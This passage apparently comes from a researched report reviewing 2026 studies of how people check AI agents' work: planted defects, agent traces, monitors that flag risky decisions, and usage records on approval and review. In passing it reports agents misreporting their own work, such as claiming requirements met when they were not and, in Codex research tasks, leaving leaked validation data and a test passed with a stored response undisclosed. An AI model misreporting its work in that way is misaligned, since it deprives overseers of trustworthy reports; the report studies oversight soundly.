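Programmers who inspect each other's code tend to find some kinds of fault more than others. *Does Order Matter?* (2026) cites research by Siy and colleagues in which 75 per cent of the defects found in review concerned how easy the code would be to maintain. Tests are used to find faults in what the code does. Review and testing could both miss the fault in the refund rule, because the code is tidy enough to satisfy a reviewer and no test includes a discounted order.

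*Does Order Matter?* cites studies that found reviewers also pay less attention to the later parts of a change. It describes the effect of a file's position on attention as better established than the effect on software quality. Reviewers may skim the last files because those files matter less, in which case skimming does little harm.

*First Come First Served* (2022) describes a controlled experiment in which people review a change to five files, without knowing that two of them contain planted defects. Half of the reviewers see one defect in the first file and the other in the last, and the rest see those two files in swapped positions. Each defect therefore appears in both positions, so a defect that is hard to see can't be mistaken for an effect of order. The researchers record which defects each person finds and how long each file is visible on the screen. If people find a defect less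 often when its file comes last, even though they keep the file open just as long, they are failing to recognise the defect rather than failing to look.

The size of a change should matter for the same reason, although this is inferred from the studies of position. Suppose a reviewer finds 80 per cent of errors in the first five files he reads, 60 per cent in the next five and 40 per cent in any after that. If errors are spread evenly, he would find 80 per cent of them in a five-file change and 55 per cent in a twenty-file change. Splitting the larger change into four reviews would help only if he started each one fresh.

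Repeated checks may also be less effective if every reviewer sees the files in the same order. If a review tool always lists files alphabetically, a second reviewer may skim the same files at the end of the list as the first did, and the two together will then find fewer errors than the formula for independent inspectors predicts. Showing the files to each reviewer in a different order would take almost no effort.

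## Experiments in which people check an AI agent's work

In 2026, several research groups gave people the finished output of an AI system and recorded which errors they found. The experiments are small, but they are much closer than studies of gauge monitoring or mammogram reading to the situation of a developer who returns from a meeting to review an agent's code.

### Thirty-six programmers and a faulty agent

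Dissanayake and colleagues gave each of their 36 participants six programming tasks. The coding agent wrote its code directly into the file. Besides running the compulsory checks, participants could read and edit the code, test it on their own inputs and question the agent.

The tasks came in two rounds of three. In each round, the agent's code was correct in one task, silently defective in another and visibly failing in the third, and the order varied between participants. Participants resolved 28 of 71 silent defects, or 39 per cent. This count excludes one participant's last silent task, in which they did nothing.

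| Task | Silent defect | Resolved | Average time (minutes) | Average confidence (out of 5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Class times | Merges classes that run back to back | 1 of 12 | 8.7 | 4.08 |
| Attendance | Drops members from their second class | 3 of 12 | 7.3 | 4.08 |
| Equipment | Keeps a machine's first reading, not its latest | 4 of 12 | 7.9 | 4.00 |
| Waiting list | Keeps the first request listed, not the earliest | 5 of 11 | 6.4 | 4.27 |
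| Tags | Treats "HIIT" and "hiit" as different tags | 6 of 12 | 10.1 | 3.83 |
| Billing | Ignores refunds | 9 of 12 | 6.1 | 4.50 |

Each task was attempted about 12 times, so these rates are rough, but the range from 8 to 75 per cent is probably too wide to be due to chance. The average therefore depends heavily on which defects the researchers planted, and a different set of six could easily have given an average of 20 or 60 per cent.

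Most participants found the billing defect, which resembles the refund rule in the invented shop. Their task brief set out every requirement, including what to do with refunds, so they could test each one. The shop's developer, however, has no list that mentions discounted orders.

Programmers more skilled in Python resolved more of the silent defects. Beginners resolved 17 per cent, intermediate programmers 39 per cent and advanced programmers 57 per cent, although there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. Experience with AI agents made no detectable difference, which fits Parasuraman and Manzey's finding that simple practice does not overcome complacency. The better results of skilled programmers support Bainbridge's concern that supervisors need the skills they have stopped using.

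### From checking to repair

Dissanayake and colleagues also worked out how far each attempt got. In the billing task, rerunning the supplied example or asking the agent to check its code might not expose the defect. A test with a cancelled charge is relevant but tests the wrong part of the task. If the participant enters a charge and an equal refund, the total should be zero, but the faulty code returns the full charge. The participant still has to realise that this total is wrong and then repair the code.

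| How far the participant got | Silent defects |
|---|---|
| Ran only the compulsory checks | 6 |
| Checked in a general way | 23 |
| Tested a specific risk, but not the one that mattered | 5 |
| Produced evidence of the defect but misread it | 5 |
| Recognised the defect but did not repair it | 4 |
| Repaired the defect | 28 |

In 65 of the 71 cases, participants did more than the compulsory checks, so a reminder to check would have changed little. They failed mostly because they did not ask what specifically might be wrong. For 29 of the 43 defects that stayed in the code, no one had tested a specific requirement. When participants did produce evidence that revealed a defect, they usually recognised it and repaired the code. They misread the evidence in only five cases, where they resembled the test-track drivers who watched the obstacle and never steered.

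The detection probability p is the probability that someone finds an error, whether or not they repair it. In thirty participants' attempts, a targeted test led to recognition of the error, and two more attempts ended in a repair without such a test, so p is about 0.45. A team that measures p with seeded faults should decide beforehand whether to count errors found or errors repaired, because a defect that someone recognises but leaves in place does the same damage as one that nobody noticed.

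### Confidence after a miss

After each task, participants rated how confident they were that their solution met all the requirements. They gave a 4 or 5 out of 5 in 34 of the 43 tasks in which they had left a silent defect in place. Average confidence was only slightly higher when they had resolved the defect (4.30 against 4.12 in the first round, and 4.22 against 3.94 in the second).

Theories of monitoring predict poor calibration when feedback comes late. In this experiment, participants saw the results of their first three solutions before starting the second round, yet their average confidence on silent defects barely fell, from 4.17 to 4.09. Late feedback therefore can't fully explain the poor calibration. Participants whose solution passes every test they thought of have good reason to feel confident, and they can't tell that they missed a test.

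Participants also rated how thoroughly they had checked, and these ratings were more informative. The sixteen people who resolved one silent defect and missed the other rated themselves, on average, 0.93 points more thorough on the task where they resolved it. The ratings were useful only for comparing the same person's tasks, since people who generally gave high ratings did not check more than others. Participants also gave the ratings afterwards, so finding a bug may have made them feel more thorough.

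Participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks in which they caught the silent defect and 5.8 minutes on tasks in which they missed it. Some of the extra time must have gone into repairing and retesting the code, so the difference overstates how much longer they searched. The tasks that took longest also didn't have the best results. People spent more time on the class times than on the bills, but found the defect in only one case out of 12, compared with nine out of 12 for the bills. A minimum review time would probably make reviews longer without catching many more errors.

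Participants spent 62 per cent of the time not typing when they resolved a defect and 43 per cent when they missed it. They may have used the extra time to read and think. Eye movements, heart measurements and keystroke rate did not reliably distinguish the two outcomes.

### Improvement in the second round

Participants resolved 10 of 36 silent defects in the first round and 18 of 35 in the second. In both rounds, they went beyond the compulsory checks in about 92 per cent of cases. Their checks were more often relevant in the second round (63 per cent, up from 50), though this difference could be due to chance. The clearest change was in how often participants recognised a defect when they had produced evidence of it, which rose from 11 of 15 cases to 19 of 20.

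One participant, surprised by a failed solution, said of the second round that "there might be a trap in the questions". That is a reasonable suspicion in an experiment, where researchers choose the questions. Correct solutions, silent defects and visible defects also came in the same order in both rounds, so an alert participant could have guessed which task to distrust. Practice with the interface may have helped too. The improvement can't be attributed to the feedback alone, and it is unclear how much of it would carry over to everyday work with an agent, where nobody plants defects.

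People did considerably better at finding defects in the second half of the session, which counts against one worry, that this ability declines over a session of this length.

### The task after a visible failure

The experiment found no overall sign that a visible failure made people check the agent's later work more carefully, although one person interviewed beforehand recalled that an invented citation had "snapped me out of it". Participants resolved 39 per cent of the silent defects that came before the round's visible failure and 40 per cent of those that came after it.

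Among the later silent defects, however, participants resolved 12 of the 24 that immediately followed a visible failure, but 1 of 11 when one correct task came in between. Dissanayake and colleagues suggest that a failure renews people's scrutiny and that a single success is enough to weaken it again.

Only six people had the correct task in between. Five of them supplied two results and the sixth supplied one, because a result is missing. The 11 results are therefore not independent, and a few weaker programmers could account for most of the difference. Even if the results were independent, 1 success in 11 would be compatible with a true rate anywhere from almost zero to 41 per cent. The researchers' test by participant gives a p-value of 0.046, just under the usual threshold, and they present the result as suggestive. The published counts are also off by one, since 12 and 1 make 13 successes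 in 35, which is 37 per cent rather than the reported 40. Adding the missing success would change the larger group's rate only slightly but would double the smaller group's.

The size of the drop is also odd. The rate fell to 9 per cent, from 39 per cent before the failure. If a failure made people more careful and a success only undid that, the rate should have returned to roughly 39 per cent. Either success made people less careful than they were at the start, or something else about those six people or their tasks caused the drop. The researchers still found a difference after adjusting for the difficulty of each task, but no adjustment can make up for so few people.

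This drop does not suggest a vigilance decrement, because the two groups differed by one intervening success, which takes only a few minutes. Participants also worked at their own pace and did better later in the session. If the drop is real, it is closer to complacency, though it developed unusually quickly, since the drivers in the Volvo trials took weeks to relax. A larger experiment could test this by varying the number of correct tasks after a failure from none to five, with the same silent defect at the end.

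### Reading the agent's own tests

Since most participants failed to think of the right test, an obvious remedy is to have an AI system write tests for the person to read. One line that defines correct behaviour should be easier to read than the code. Kaufman and Murali (2026), in *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions*, examined whether people can tell when such a line is wrong.

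An assertion is a line of code that stops the program with an error if a stated condition is false. In the study, 86 Python programmers each saw ten short functions, along with a language model's assertion about each function's result. Half of the assertions were wrong. One function checks whether any two numbers in a list are closer together than a given limit, but its assertion skips pairs of equal numbers, which are as close as two numbers can be. As with the refund rule, the assertion looks sensible unless the reader thinks of the case it omits.

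Programmers judged 74 per cent of the correct assertions correctly, but only 49 per cent of the wrong ones. Their confidence was about 4 out of 5 in both cases. If identifying a wrong assertion counts as a hit, their hit rate was 0.49 and their false-alarm rate was 0.26. This gives a sensitivity d′ of about 0.6, which means they could tell correct assertions from wrong ones, but not well, and a criterion c of 0.3, which means they leaned towards approval.

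The researchers also varied the plain-language comment explaining each assertion. Comments did not help overall. People were less accurate with inaccurate or incomplete comments than with exact ones, but their average confidence was higher than with no comment (4.25 versus 3.99). An agent's summary has much the same role in a review, which is another reason to read the code before the summary.

Ten other programmers thought aloud while judging assertions. They often compared each part of the assertion with the function's description. This method works when the assertion contradicts the description, but fails when each part matches and the logic is wrong. The functions were short puzzles, and the assertions came from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, both old models. Newer models probably make fewer such mistakes, but the experiment gives no reason to think people would find the remaining ones easier to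 spot.

In Dissanayake and colleagues' experiment, some participants asked the agent to generate tests and then ran them. Such tests can be useful, but if the agent's code is based on a wrong interpretation of a requirement, its tests may be based on the same one. A person therefore still has to judge whether the tests match the requirements, although the tests are shorter than the code.

### A clearer record of what the agent did

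Reviewers might also do better with a clearer view of the agent's steps. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies of this idea, each with 12 employees of a large technology company. The agent, Magentic-UI, looks things up and fills in forms on websites. It records its plans, actions and screenshots in a trace.

In the first study, participants ran three jobs at once with the ordinary trace. One job was to work out how much a family would save with annual passes to an aquarium. Ten of the 12 completed attempts ended with a wrong answer. In six of them, the agent had estimated the child's price after failing to find it. Three participants noticed, but none of them got the right answer. The trace showed the estimate, but people found the trace long and repetitive, and many looked mainly at the final result.

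The second study compared three summaries of finished jobs. A flowchart showed the agent's steps, a short text with citations explained the answer, and a specification listed the job's requirements and the agent's assumptions. Participants recognised 9 of 23 wrong answers with the flowchart, 12 of 23 with the citations and 15 of 23 with the specification. Each summary was shown with a different set of jobs, only two of which had wrong answers, so the ranking may reflect the jobs. Participants' written comments on their mistakes are more informative, and show that they often accepted a wrong answer because the agent's process seemed reasonable. A reasonable process is weak evidence that the answer is right, because an agent can visit the right website and still read the wrong price.

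For the third study, the researchers built the specification into the trace, so that clicking on a requirement led to the relevant screenshot. Each of 12 new participants judged four answers with the original display and four with the new interface, and half of the answers were wrong. Participants were asked to imagine that they had given the agent the task earlier and were now returning to it, as in asynchronous delegation. Overall accuracy was 72.9 per cent with the original display and 77.1 per cent with the new interface. The counts in the table are calculated from the averages the researchers report.

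| | Original display | New interface |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers rejected | 13 of 24 | 13 of 24 |
| Right answers accepted | 22 of 24 | 24 of 24 |
| Average time to reject a wrong answer | 271 seconds | 230 seconds |
| Confidence when accepting a wrong answer (out of 7) | 3.64 | 4.82 |
| Confidence when accepting a right answer (out of 7) | 5.05 | 4.71 |

The new interface did not help people find more errors. The small gain in accuracy came entirely from two fewer false alarms. People who found an error found it about 40 seconds sooner, though with so few people this could be chance.

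The change in confidence is the more worrying result. With the original display, people who accepted a wrong answer were noticeably less sure than people who accepted a right one, so a team could have sent every hesitant approval to a second reviewer. With the new interface, that difference in confidence disappeared. The averages for wrong answers are based on 11 acceptances in each condition, and the interval for the increase in confidence only just excludes zero, so a larger study might find a smaller effect.

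The interface's design is a likely explanation. It put a green tick beside each requirement the agent reported meeting, even when the report was wrong. People were in effect reading the agent's own account of its work in a more convincing format. Ticks based on independent tests might have justified the extra confidence.

Participants could also use the browser freely, and many did the job themselves, which may have narrowed the difference between the displays. In ordinary work, doing the job yourself would defeat the purpose of delegating it, and several of these participants said they would not make that effort in everyday life.

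### The effort of verification

Checking takes effort even when it succeeds. Guangrui Fan, Dandan Liu, Lihu Pan and Rui Zhang measured this effort for a paper at CHI 2026, a conference on how people use computers. *When Help Hurts*, a review of their paper by CHI 2026 map, describes 60 participants and three Python tasks. The researchers compared working without AI with three kinds of help from the same model: suggestions within the code, a chat, and structured prompts.

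With AI help, people finished sooner, produced more correct code and reported a lower workload. The researchers measured verification load with an index that combined signs of checking and repair: failed runs, the time before the code first compiled, rewritten code, pauses, and switches between activities. According to CHI 2026 map, stress and fatigue rose during the tasks, and verification load partly accounted for the rise. The review gives no effect sizes. The experimenters varied the kind of help, not the load itself, so frequent failures may simply have been both tiring and slow to fix.

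*Feeling Easier, Working Harder* (2026) seems to contradict the finding of lower workload. When people had to understand existing code, AI assistance increased their workload regardless of the code's size or their experience. The paper attributes this to the added task of comparing the assistant's output with their own understanding of the code. The two results are compatible if AI help saves the effort of writing but adds the effort of checking, because people who only have to understand code have no writing to save. Someone reviewing an agent's finished work may be in the same position, since the agent has already done the writing and only the checking is left.

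Fan and colleagues' index counts pauses as part of the burden of verification, whereas in Dissanayake and colleagues' experiment the people who found defects spent less of their time typing. Both may be right, because people who pause may be doing the hard work of thinking of the missing test. A company that tried to reduce verification load by eliminating pauses could therefore stop people from checking the work.

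Rising fatigue is the closest any of these studies comes to showing a decline over time, but it does not show that people found fewer errors. Someone can be tired and still check carefully, particularly on a third and final task.

### Short sessions and frequent errors

None of these experiments tests a long review session. Participants checked a handful of items and finished within an hour or so. Kaufman and Murali chose ten assertions because people in a pilot study began to lose attention after that number. This was sensible for an experiment about judgement, but it excluded the decline in attention that a vigilance researcher would want to study. A developer with forty changed files to read may have to continue well past that point.

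Errors were also far more common than in most delegated work. A third of the tasks in Dissanayake and colleagues' experiment had a silent defect and another third a visible one. Half of Kaufman and Murali's assertions were wrong, as were two-thirds of the answers in Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues' second study and half of those in their third. Inspectors miss a larger share of faults when faults are rare, so these detection rates may overstate how many errors people would catch if their agent made one serious error in a hundred jobs. Low stakes bias the rates downward. One participant in Dissanayake and colleagues' experiment said that the tasks "felt low stakes" and that they would have checked more if the work had mattered. The two biases may not cancel out, and no study here measures either.

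The experiments also end too soon to show when people would have found the errors they missed. Fan and colleagues included a small check the next day, but otherwise the experiments ended with the session, before any consequence, such as a refund going out or a bookkeeper complaining, could reveal an error. The studies can therefore help to estimate p for a single check, but they contain no information about discovery delay or about whether a second look the next morning would have caught the missed errors.

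### Choosing which decisions to verify

If people fail mainly because they don't know what to test, a list of the agent's riskiest decisions might help more than a better record of everything it did. Sun, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *What Did the Agent Actually Do?*, examine whether a language model can write such a list. The model, which they call a monitor, reads the agent's work and points out consequential decisions that the user should verify, with the evidence for each.

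Their benchmark has three parts with 100 examples each. In one part, the researchers deleted requirements from a task's documentation, and the monitor has to notice behaviour in the code that the documentation doesn't specify. In another, they changed five behaviours in a working program so that it no longer matched its documentation but still passed its existing tests. The refund rule would fit here if the shop's documents specified how to treat discounts. The last part uses real sessions in which a user later objected to something the agent had done, such as a clean-up that might delete saved data. The monitor sees only what happened before the objection.

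The researchers also built a tool that sorts the evidence before the monitor reads it. For each session, it groups what the user asked for, what the agent did and what the agent replied, and links each group to the original record. It uses fixed rules rather than a language model, so it can't add new claims.

Eight models acted as monitors. In the real sessions, they cited at least one relevant piece of evidence in 34 to 55 per cent of cases without the tool and in 37 to 61 per cent with it, and all eight improved. With the tool, their scores for understanding what had changed in the altered programs ranged from 0.16 to 0.73 out of 1, so the choice of monitor matters more than the tool does. Monitors did worst on the longest records, which are the ones people most need help with. Among three of the models, the average share of real sessions with a relevant citation fell from 67 per cent for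 the shortest records to 42 per cent for the longest, and the tool recovered about 11 points of the loss.

The real sessions include only decisions that a user noticed and objected to, so they have the same gap as any log of known errors. A monitor could do well on them and still miss the kind of decision that nobody notices for weeks. The share of cases with a relevant citation also doesn't count false alarms, which Sun and colleagues assess separately. False alarms matter because a monitor that flags fifty decisions in every job leaves the user to choose among them.

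Sun and colleagues also built their method into a review tool for Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, and applied it to five research tasks. In one, validation data had leaked into training and produced an apparent gain. In another, a test of a live connection had passed by using a stored response. Codex disclosed these problems only with the review tool. These are five chosen cases, and the main experiments score models rather than people who use the models' lists.

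Whether such a list raises p depends on how people treat what is not on it. Let m be the share of errors that the monitor flags, a the share of flagged errors that the reviewer then recognises, and b the share of unflagged errors that the reviewer still finds. Then

p = m × a + (1 − m) × b

Suppose a reviewer finds 40 per cent of errors unaided. With a monitor, he recognises 80 per cent of the flagged errors but skims the rest of the work, finding only 10 per cent of the unflagged errors (b = 0.10). If the monitor flags 60 per cent of errors, the or overall share he finds, p, rises to 0.52. If it flags 40 per cent, p falls to 0.38, slightly worse than with no monitor. The false confidence reported in Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues' third study is a reason to expect some skimming. A team could measure b directly by planting a few errors that it knows the monitor does not flag.

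## Usage records, surveys and interviews on delegation to agents

Records of ordinary work cover many more people than the experiments do, over many months, but they don't show which errors people missed. Together with surveys and interviews, they give some evidence about attention (what people look at and when), and much less about whether people notice errors or what harm the missed ones do.

### Experienced users of Claude Code

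Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) draws on records from Claude Code, the company's coding agent. By default, users must approve each action, but they can switch to full automatic approval. People with fewer than 50 sessions used automatic approval in about 20 per cent of sessions, and by 750 sessions the share was over 40 per cent.

This looks like the complacency of the drivers in the Volvo trials, but experienced users also interrupted the agent more often. People with about ten sessions interrupted it in 5 per cent of turns, and more experienced people in about 9 per cent. A turn lasts from when the agent starts working until it finishes, asks a question or is stopped. Anthropic interprets the two trends as a change of strategy, in which new users check each action beforehand, while experienced users let the agent work and step in when something goes wrong.

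However, users may interrupt more often without paying closer attention. A user who approves actions manually can object by refusing a request, but a user with automatic approval can object during a turn only by interrupting. Suppose everyone interrupts 1 per cent of turns in sessions with manual approval and 21 per cent in sessions with automatic approval. If all sessions have the same number of turns, a rise in automatic approval from 20 to 40 per cent of sessions raises the overall interruption rate from 5 to 9 per cent, even though nobody watches more closely in either kind of session. To find out whether experienced users object more often, a researcher would have to count refused requests as well as interruptions.

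Some interruptions also require little scrutiny, since a user can notice that an agent is stuck without reading any of its code. The most common reason for interrupting was to supply missing technical context or a correction (32 per cent), but 17 per cent of interruptions occurred because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much.

Anthropic acknowledges that experienced users may attempt harder tasks, which need more input, and that some of the rise in automatic approval may come from people adjusting the default settings. The figures also cover only people who signed up after 19 September 2025, so anyone with 750 sessions by the mid-February study had averaged about five a day, which is unusually heavy use. Part of the trend may therefore reflect differences between enthusiasts and other users.

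These records mostly cover live supervision. The median turn lasted about 45 seconds, and only about one in a thousand lasted longer than 45 minutes, so few turns were long enough for the user to attend a meeting. The figures do not distinguish a user who approves every action automatically and then reads every changed line from one who reads nothing.

Anthropic's figures for its own staff come closer to linking attention with results. Between August and December 2025, the agent's success rate on the staff's hardest tasks doubled, while staff interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session. If the agent improved that much, staff had good reason to intervene less. But Claude, the model behind the agent, judged which tasks had succeeded, and it could have counted tasks with hidden errors as successes.

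The study also offers some evidence about potential harm. Claude classified nearly a million single actions by agents that run on Anthropic's models, and judged only 0.8 per cent to be irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. This suggests that most single actions could be undone if someone caught a mistake later, but a long job contains many actions. If irreversible actions were spread at random, 80 per cent of jobs with 200 actions would include at least one. The true share is probably lower, because irreversible actions probably cluster in certain kinds of work. But editing the billing file would count as reversible, even though the resulting refunds are hard to get back.

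### Reviewers who approve more over time

Yu, Liu and Zhang (2026), in *Beyond Lexical Metrics*, used public GitHub records to follow the same reviewers over time. GitHub is a website where programmers propose changes to a project as pull requests, which other people can review before the changes are added. The study covers 400 people who each reviewed at least ten pull requests from AI agents between January and July 2025, for a total of 11,429 reviews.

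The researchers divided each person's reviews into an earlier and a later half. The average approval rate rose from 30.5 to 36.6 per cent. About half of the reviewers approved more often in the later half and 28 per cent less often. Approval of pull requests from people showed no clear trend over the same months, so reviewers had not become more lenient towards everyone.

Yu and colleagues found no significant decline in any of four measures of comment quality, which might also fall if reviewers were losing interest. Across 10,104 comments, they measured the variety of words, how predictable the wording was, how often the comments referred to specific code, and whether the comments asked a question or called for a change.

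This is weaker evidence of steady attention than it seems. Someone who approves a change without reading it usually leaves no comment, so the averages exclude the most careless reviews, just as average reaction times exclude missed hazards. The comments also had a median length of only 11 words, which leaves little room for quality to vary.

Yu and colleagues used a language model to compare the meaning of reviewers' comments. They found that each reviewer's later comments differed from the earlier ones more than two random halves of that person's comments did, and they propose using this drift to monitor reviewers. But people who review the same project in the same week will tend to discuss the same things, so early and late comments would differ even if reviewing habits stayed the same. A program that used the drift to guess whether comments came from a reviewer's later half also did only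 slightly better than guessing "later" every time, scoring 0.74 compared with 0.71 on a standard measure of accuracy.

Complacency could explain the rise in approvals, but so could several other things. The agents may have improved, or people may have learned which tasks to give them. Reviewers may also have learned that some code that looked odd was sound. If f is the share of sound changes that a reviewer turns down, then

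approval rate = (1 − prevalence) × (1 − f) + prevalence × (1 − p)

The invented figures in the table give roughly the approval rates that Yu and colleagues found. For simplicity, all reviews without an approval are counted in the table as objections, although a GitHub review can also consist of comments with no verdict.

| | Prevalence of faulty changes | p | f | Approval rate | Faulty changes approved per 100 reviews |
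|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier reviews | 70% | 0.90 | 0.22 | 30% | 7 |
| Later, if reviewers miss more errors | 70% | 0.81 | 0.22 | 37% | 13 |
| Later, if agents submit fewer faulty changes | 61% | 0.90 | 0.22 | 37% | 6 |
| Later, if reviewers turn down less sound work | 70% | 0.90 | 0.01 | 37% | 7 |

The approval rate rises equally in all three cases, but the number of faulty changes approved almost doubles in one and falls slightly in another. To tell the cases apart, a researcher would need to know whether the approved code was correct. Yu and colleagues say that defect rates after merging would be the cleanest test, but their dataset doesn't include them.

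The researchers tried to separate the effect of a reviewer's experience from that of the calendar date. Approval still rose with experience, while the date made almost no difference, which is some evidence against a general improvement in agents. But reviewers gain experience as the months pass, so the two effects are hard to separate, and the researchers do not rule out better agents. If agents had improved, less checking might have been the right response, as Moray and Inagaki's objection about optimal monitoring implies.

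### A company that doubled its output

Reviewers may also check less because they have more work to review. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) analysed 196,212 pull requests by 802 developers at a software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the company's technology chief set a target for engineers to use AI to double the number of pull requests they merged within a year.

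By the end, the company labelled about 90 per cent of pull requests as written by AI. There were 3.1 times as many pull requests as in early 2025, but only 1.5 times as many people reviewing them. The share of pull requests with at least one human review fell from 89 to 68 per cent, and the share with a comment written by a human reviewer fell from 39 to 21 per cent. The share with an automated AI review rose from about 19 to 84 per cent.

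Percentages alone don't show how much work the reviewers were doing, so the counts in the table combine these shares with the growth in volume, assuming that the starting shares applied in early 2025.

| | Early 2025 | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests | 100 | 310 |
| Reviewed by a person, with a comment | 39 | 65 |
| Reviewed by a person, without a comment | 50 | 146 |
| Not reviewed by a person | 11 | 99 |

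People commented on more pull requests than before, but the number per reviewer hardly changed because there were 50% more reviewers. This matches the finding by He and colleagues that the median reviewer kept commenting on about three reviews a month, while approvals without comment roughly doubled. Reviewers seem to have commented about as much as before and approved much of the additional work without comment. A careful reviewer may find nothing to object to, so an approval without comment doesn't prove that nobody read the code.

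The decline in review looks more like an effect of competing tasks, which also encouraged neglect in Parasuraman's gauge experiments, than of misplaced trust in AI. When He and colleagues compared pull requests by the same author in the same month, allowing for size, they found that after the target was set, those labelled as written by AI were about as likely as the others to get a human review. The AI-labelled pull requests also received about 9 per cent more human comments and took about 20 per cent longer to get from the first human review to a merge.

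Quality did not obviously fall when people reviewed less. The share of pull requests that people merged fell from 91 to 85 per cent, and the share that were reverts, which undo an earlier change, fell slightly. Within 14 days of merging a pull request written by AI, authors were no more likely to submit a bug fix to the same repository than a new feature. He and colleagues take these results as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but caution that the results do not capture defects, incidents and code that becomes hard to maintain.

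The merge rate is the weakest of these measures because it depends partly on the judgement of the reviewers whose attention is in doubt. The refund rule, for example, would count as a successful merge. When the bookkeeper noticed the wrong payments three weeks later, the developer would probably correct one line instead of reverting the feature, and the correction would fall outside the 14-day period.

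Growth in the number of changes also makes reverts look rarer. Suppose people revert 2 per cent of changes three months after merging them, and the number of changes grows by 10 per cent a month. Each month's reverts then equal only about 1.5 per cent of that month's changes, because they undo work from three months earlier, when people merged fewer changes.

*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examines pull requests from 224 organisations. About 80 per cent of pull requests without detectable use of AI had a formal review by someone other than the author. The rate for those with detectable use was typically lower, by a median of 8.1 percentage points. But the gap disappears when the figures are weighted by contributor, which suggests that a few very active contributors account for it.

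Who submits the work may also affect how closely it is checked. *On Autopilot?* (2026) finds that most open-source pull requests that people wrote with AI closed without an explicit review. Among these, pull requests from developers with little ownership of the code got faster approval and less scrutiny than those from core members, while work written only by people showed the opposite pattern. This may be a reason for concern, but newcomers may also receive more small, simple tasks, which need less review.

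### Reviewing code and approving actions

These review rates all describe checks on the agent's output, but people can also check the actions an agent takes while producing it. A code reviewer can read the finished text and return to it the next day, whereas someone approving an action has to predict its effects.

Some effects of an action never appear in the code. If the agent copied customers' payment details to an outside service while testing the refund feature, even a careful reading of the billing file would not reveal it. A team therefore can't use the p it measured for code review to estimate how many harmful actions people would stop.

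*From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 developers in August and September 2026 about how they review agents' code and approve agents' actions. Among the 105 who carefully reviewed most or all of the code their agents wrote, 64 (61 per cent) often approved at least one type of action without close review. Among the other developers, 65 of 97 (67 per cent) did so.

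The small difference could easily be due to chance, but the survey doesn't rule out a real difference between the two groups. The odds ratio is 0.77 (95 per cent confidence interval 0.41 to 1.42), so careful code reviewers could be considerably more careful about actions than others, or somewhat less careful.

The 61 per cent is the share of developers who often approve at least one of the survey's seven types of action without a close look, so it is not a rate of careless approvals either. For single types, the share of all developers ranged from 21 per cent for reading secrets and other sensitive files to 36 per cent for using the internet or outside services. Wu and colleagues point out that approving a familiar or low-risk action without a close look can be reasonable.

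Developers who inspected the changed lines were less likely to approve destructive commands, or changes to live systems, without close review. But among developers who knew of a security or privacy incident or worrying practice involving agents, 70 per cent often approved some type of action without close review, compared with 43 per cent of those who did not. This association remained after the researchers allowed for how often and how long people had used agents. They cannot say whether the knowledge or the approval habit came first, but the result gives a team little reason to rely on warnings alone.

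Developers reported giving agents somewhat less freedom in security work than in writing documentation, though the gap would presumably be much larger if they matched their checking to the stakes. Differences between activities explained only about 2 per cent of the variation in the freedom they reported giving, while differences between developers explained about 28 per cent. Wu and colleagues suggest that habit may matter more than stakes, and that many agents encourage this by applying one permission setting to a whole session.

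Frequent approval requests may make people careless. The programmer Simon Willison argues that people who have to click "OK" every few steps will not keep agents safe, and he prefers a mode that decides automatically which actions to allow, though he accepts that it will also let some damaging actions through. His argument rests on experience, but it helps explain why a rise in automatic approval need not make work less safe. If a user was already approving every request without reading it, they will not catch fewer damaging actions when the requests are removed.

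Only 20 per cent of Wu and colleagues' respondents said they logged or audited agents' actions, so most would have trouble discovering later any action that left no trace in the code.

All these figures are self-reported, and respondents may have forgotten or exaggerated how closely they looked. Half agreed that they sometimes approved code they did not fully understand because rewriting it would take too long. The true share could well be higher, since this is embarrassing to admit. The survey also does not measure how many errors got through.

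### What developers say about their checking

In the survey, 57 per cent of developers said they watched the agent's output and intervened when needed, but the developers whom Dhanorkar and colleagues interviewed rarely did. The interviews took place a year earlier and mostly with developers at one company, so practices may differ. The survey's wording may also matter, because a developer who glances at the screen now and then could truthfully say the same.

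In interviews, developers described precautions that approval records don't show. Some listed files that the agent must never delete. Many agreed a plan with the agent before it started, or divided a large task into parts that they could test separately. These precautions can prevent errors or make them easier to find, so a developer who reads less of the finished work may have taken more precautions before the agent started. This lends some support to Anthropic's idea of a change of strategy.

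Developers also checked more closely when the stakes were higher. One approved every line of code that would become part of a larger system, while another was content to let an agent "run wild" on a prototype. A researcher who looked only at the prototype reviews might mistake a sensible choice to check less for complacency.

Some of the developers' shortcuts were risky. They often treated the agreed plan as a faithful account of what the agent had done, and skimmed summaries for signs of trouble. When they used an unfamiliar technology, they tended to trust the agent because they could not judge its work. One developer had released a feature in Go, a programming language they had not known a month earlier, and said of the code, "I reviewed every line and they looked legit." This would look like a thorough review in a log of opened files, but someone new to a language can read every line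 and still miss what an expert would notice.

Each correction also creates more checking, because an agent asked to fix one error may change other parts of the code, and the developer then has to read all of it again. A developer who finds three errors one at a time may face four full reviews, and so has a strong incentive to skim the last one.

Shukla, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Hedwig*, surveyed 21 engineers, nearly all with at least eight years of programming experience. Thirteen named subtle bugs that pass review as a leading concern, and twelve worried about losing their own understanding of the code. Eleven wanted the agent to check in with them at important milestones. These answers don't show how often bugs actually pass the engineers' reviews.

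Shukla and colleagues used the survey to design Hedwig, a coding agent that learns from a developer's past decisions when to ask for approval. After several approvals in one part of a project, it asks less often about similar changes there. This could spare people pointless questions, but it also treats approval as a sign that the earlier work was sound. If a developer approved the work without reading it, Hedwig would still learn to ask less often. Test results and fixed limits set by the developer provide some protection, but neither would catch the refund rule.

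The evidence for Hedwig comes from simulated developers. In a test with 11 operations, a separate AI model judged that a cautious developer would want to be asked about four. Hedwig asked about all four and two others, while Claude Code, with written instructions to be cautious, asked about two of the four. The single run had no human users, so it can't show whether people would answer the questions Hedwig still asks more carefully.

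### When the method matters as well as the result

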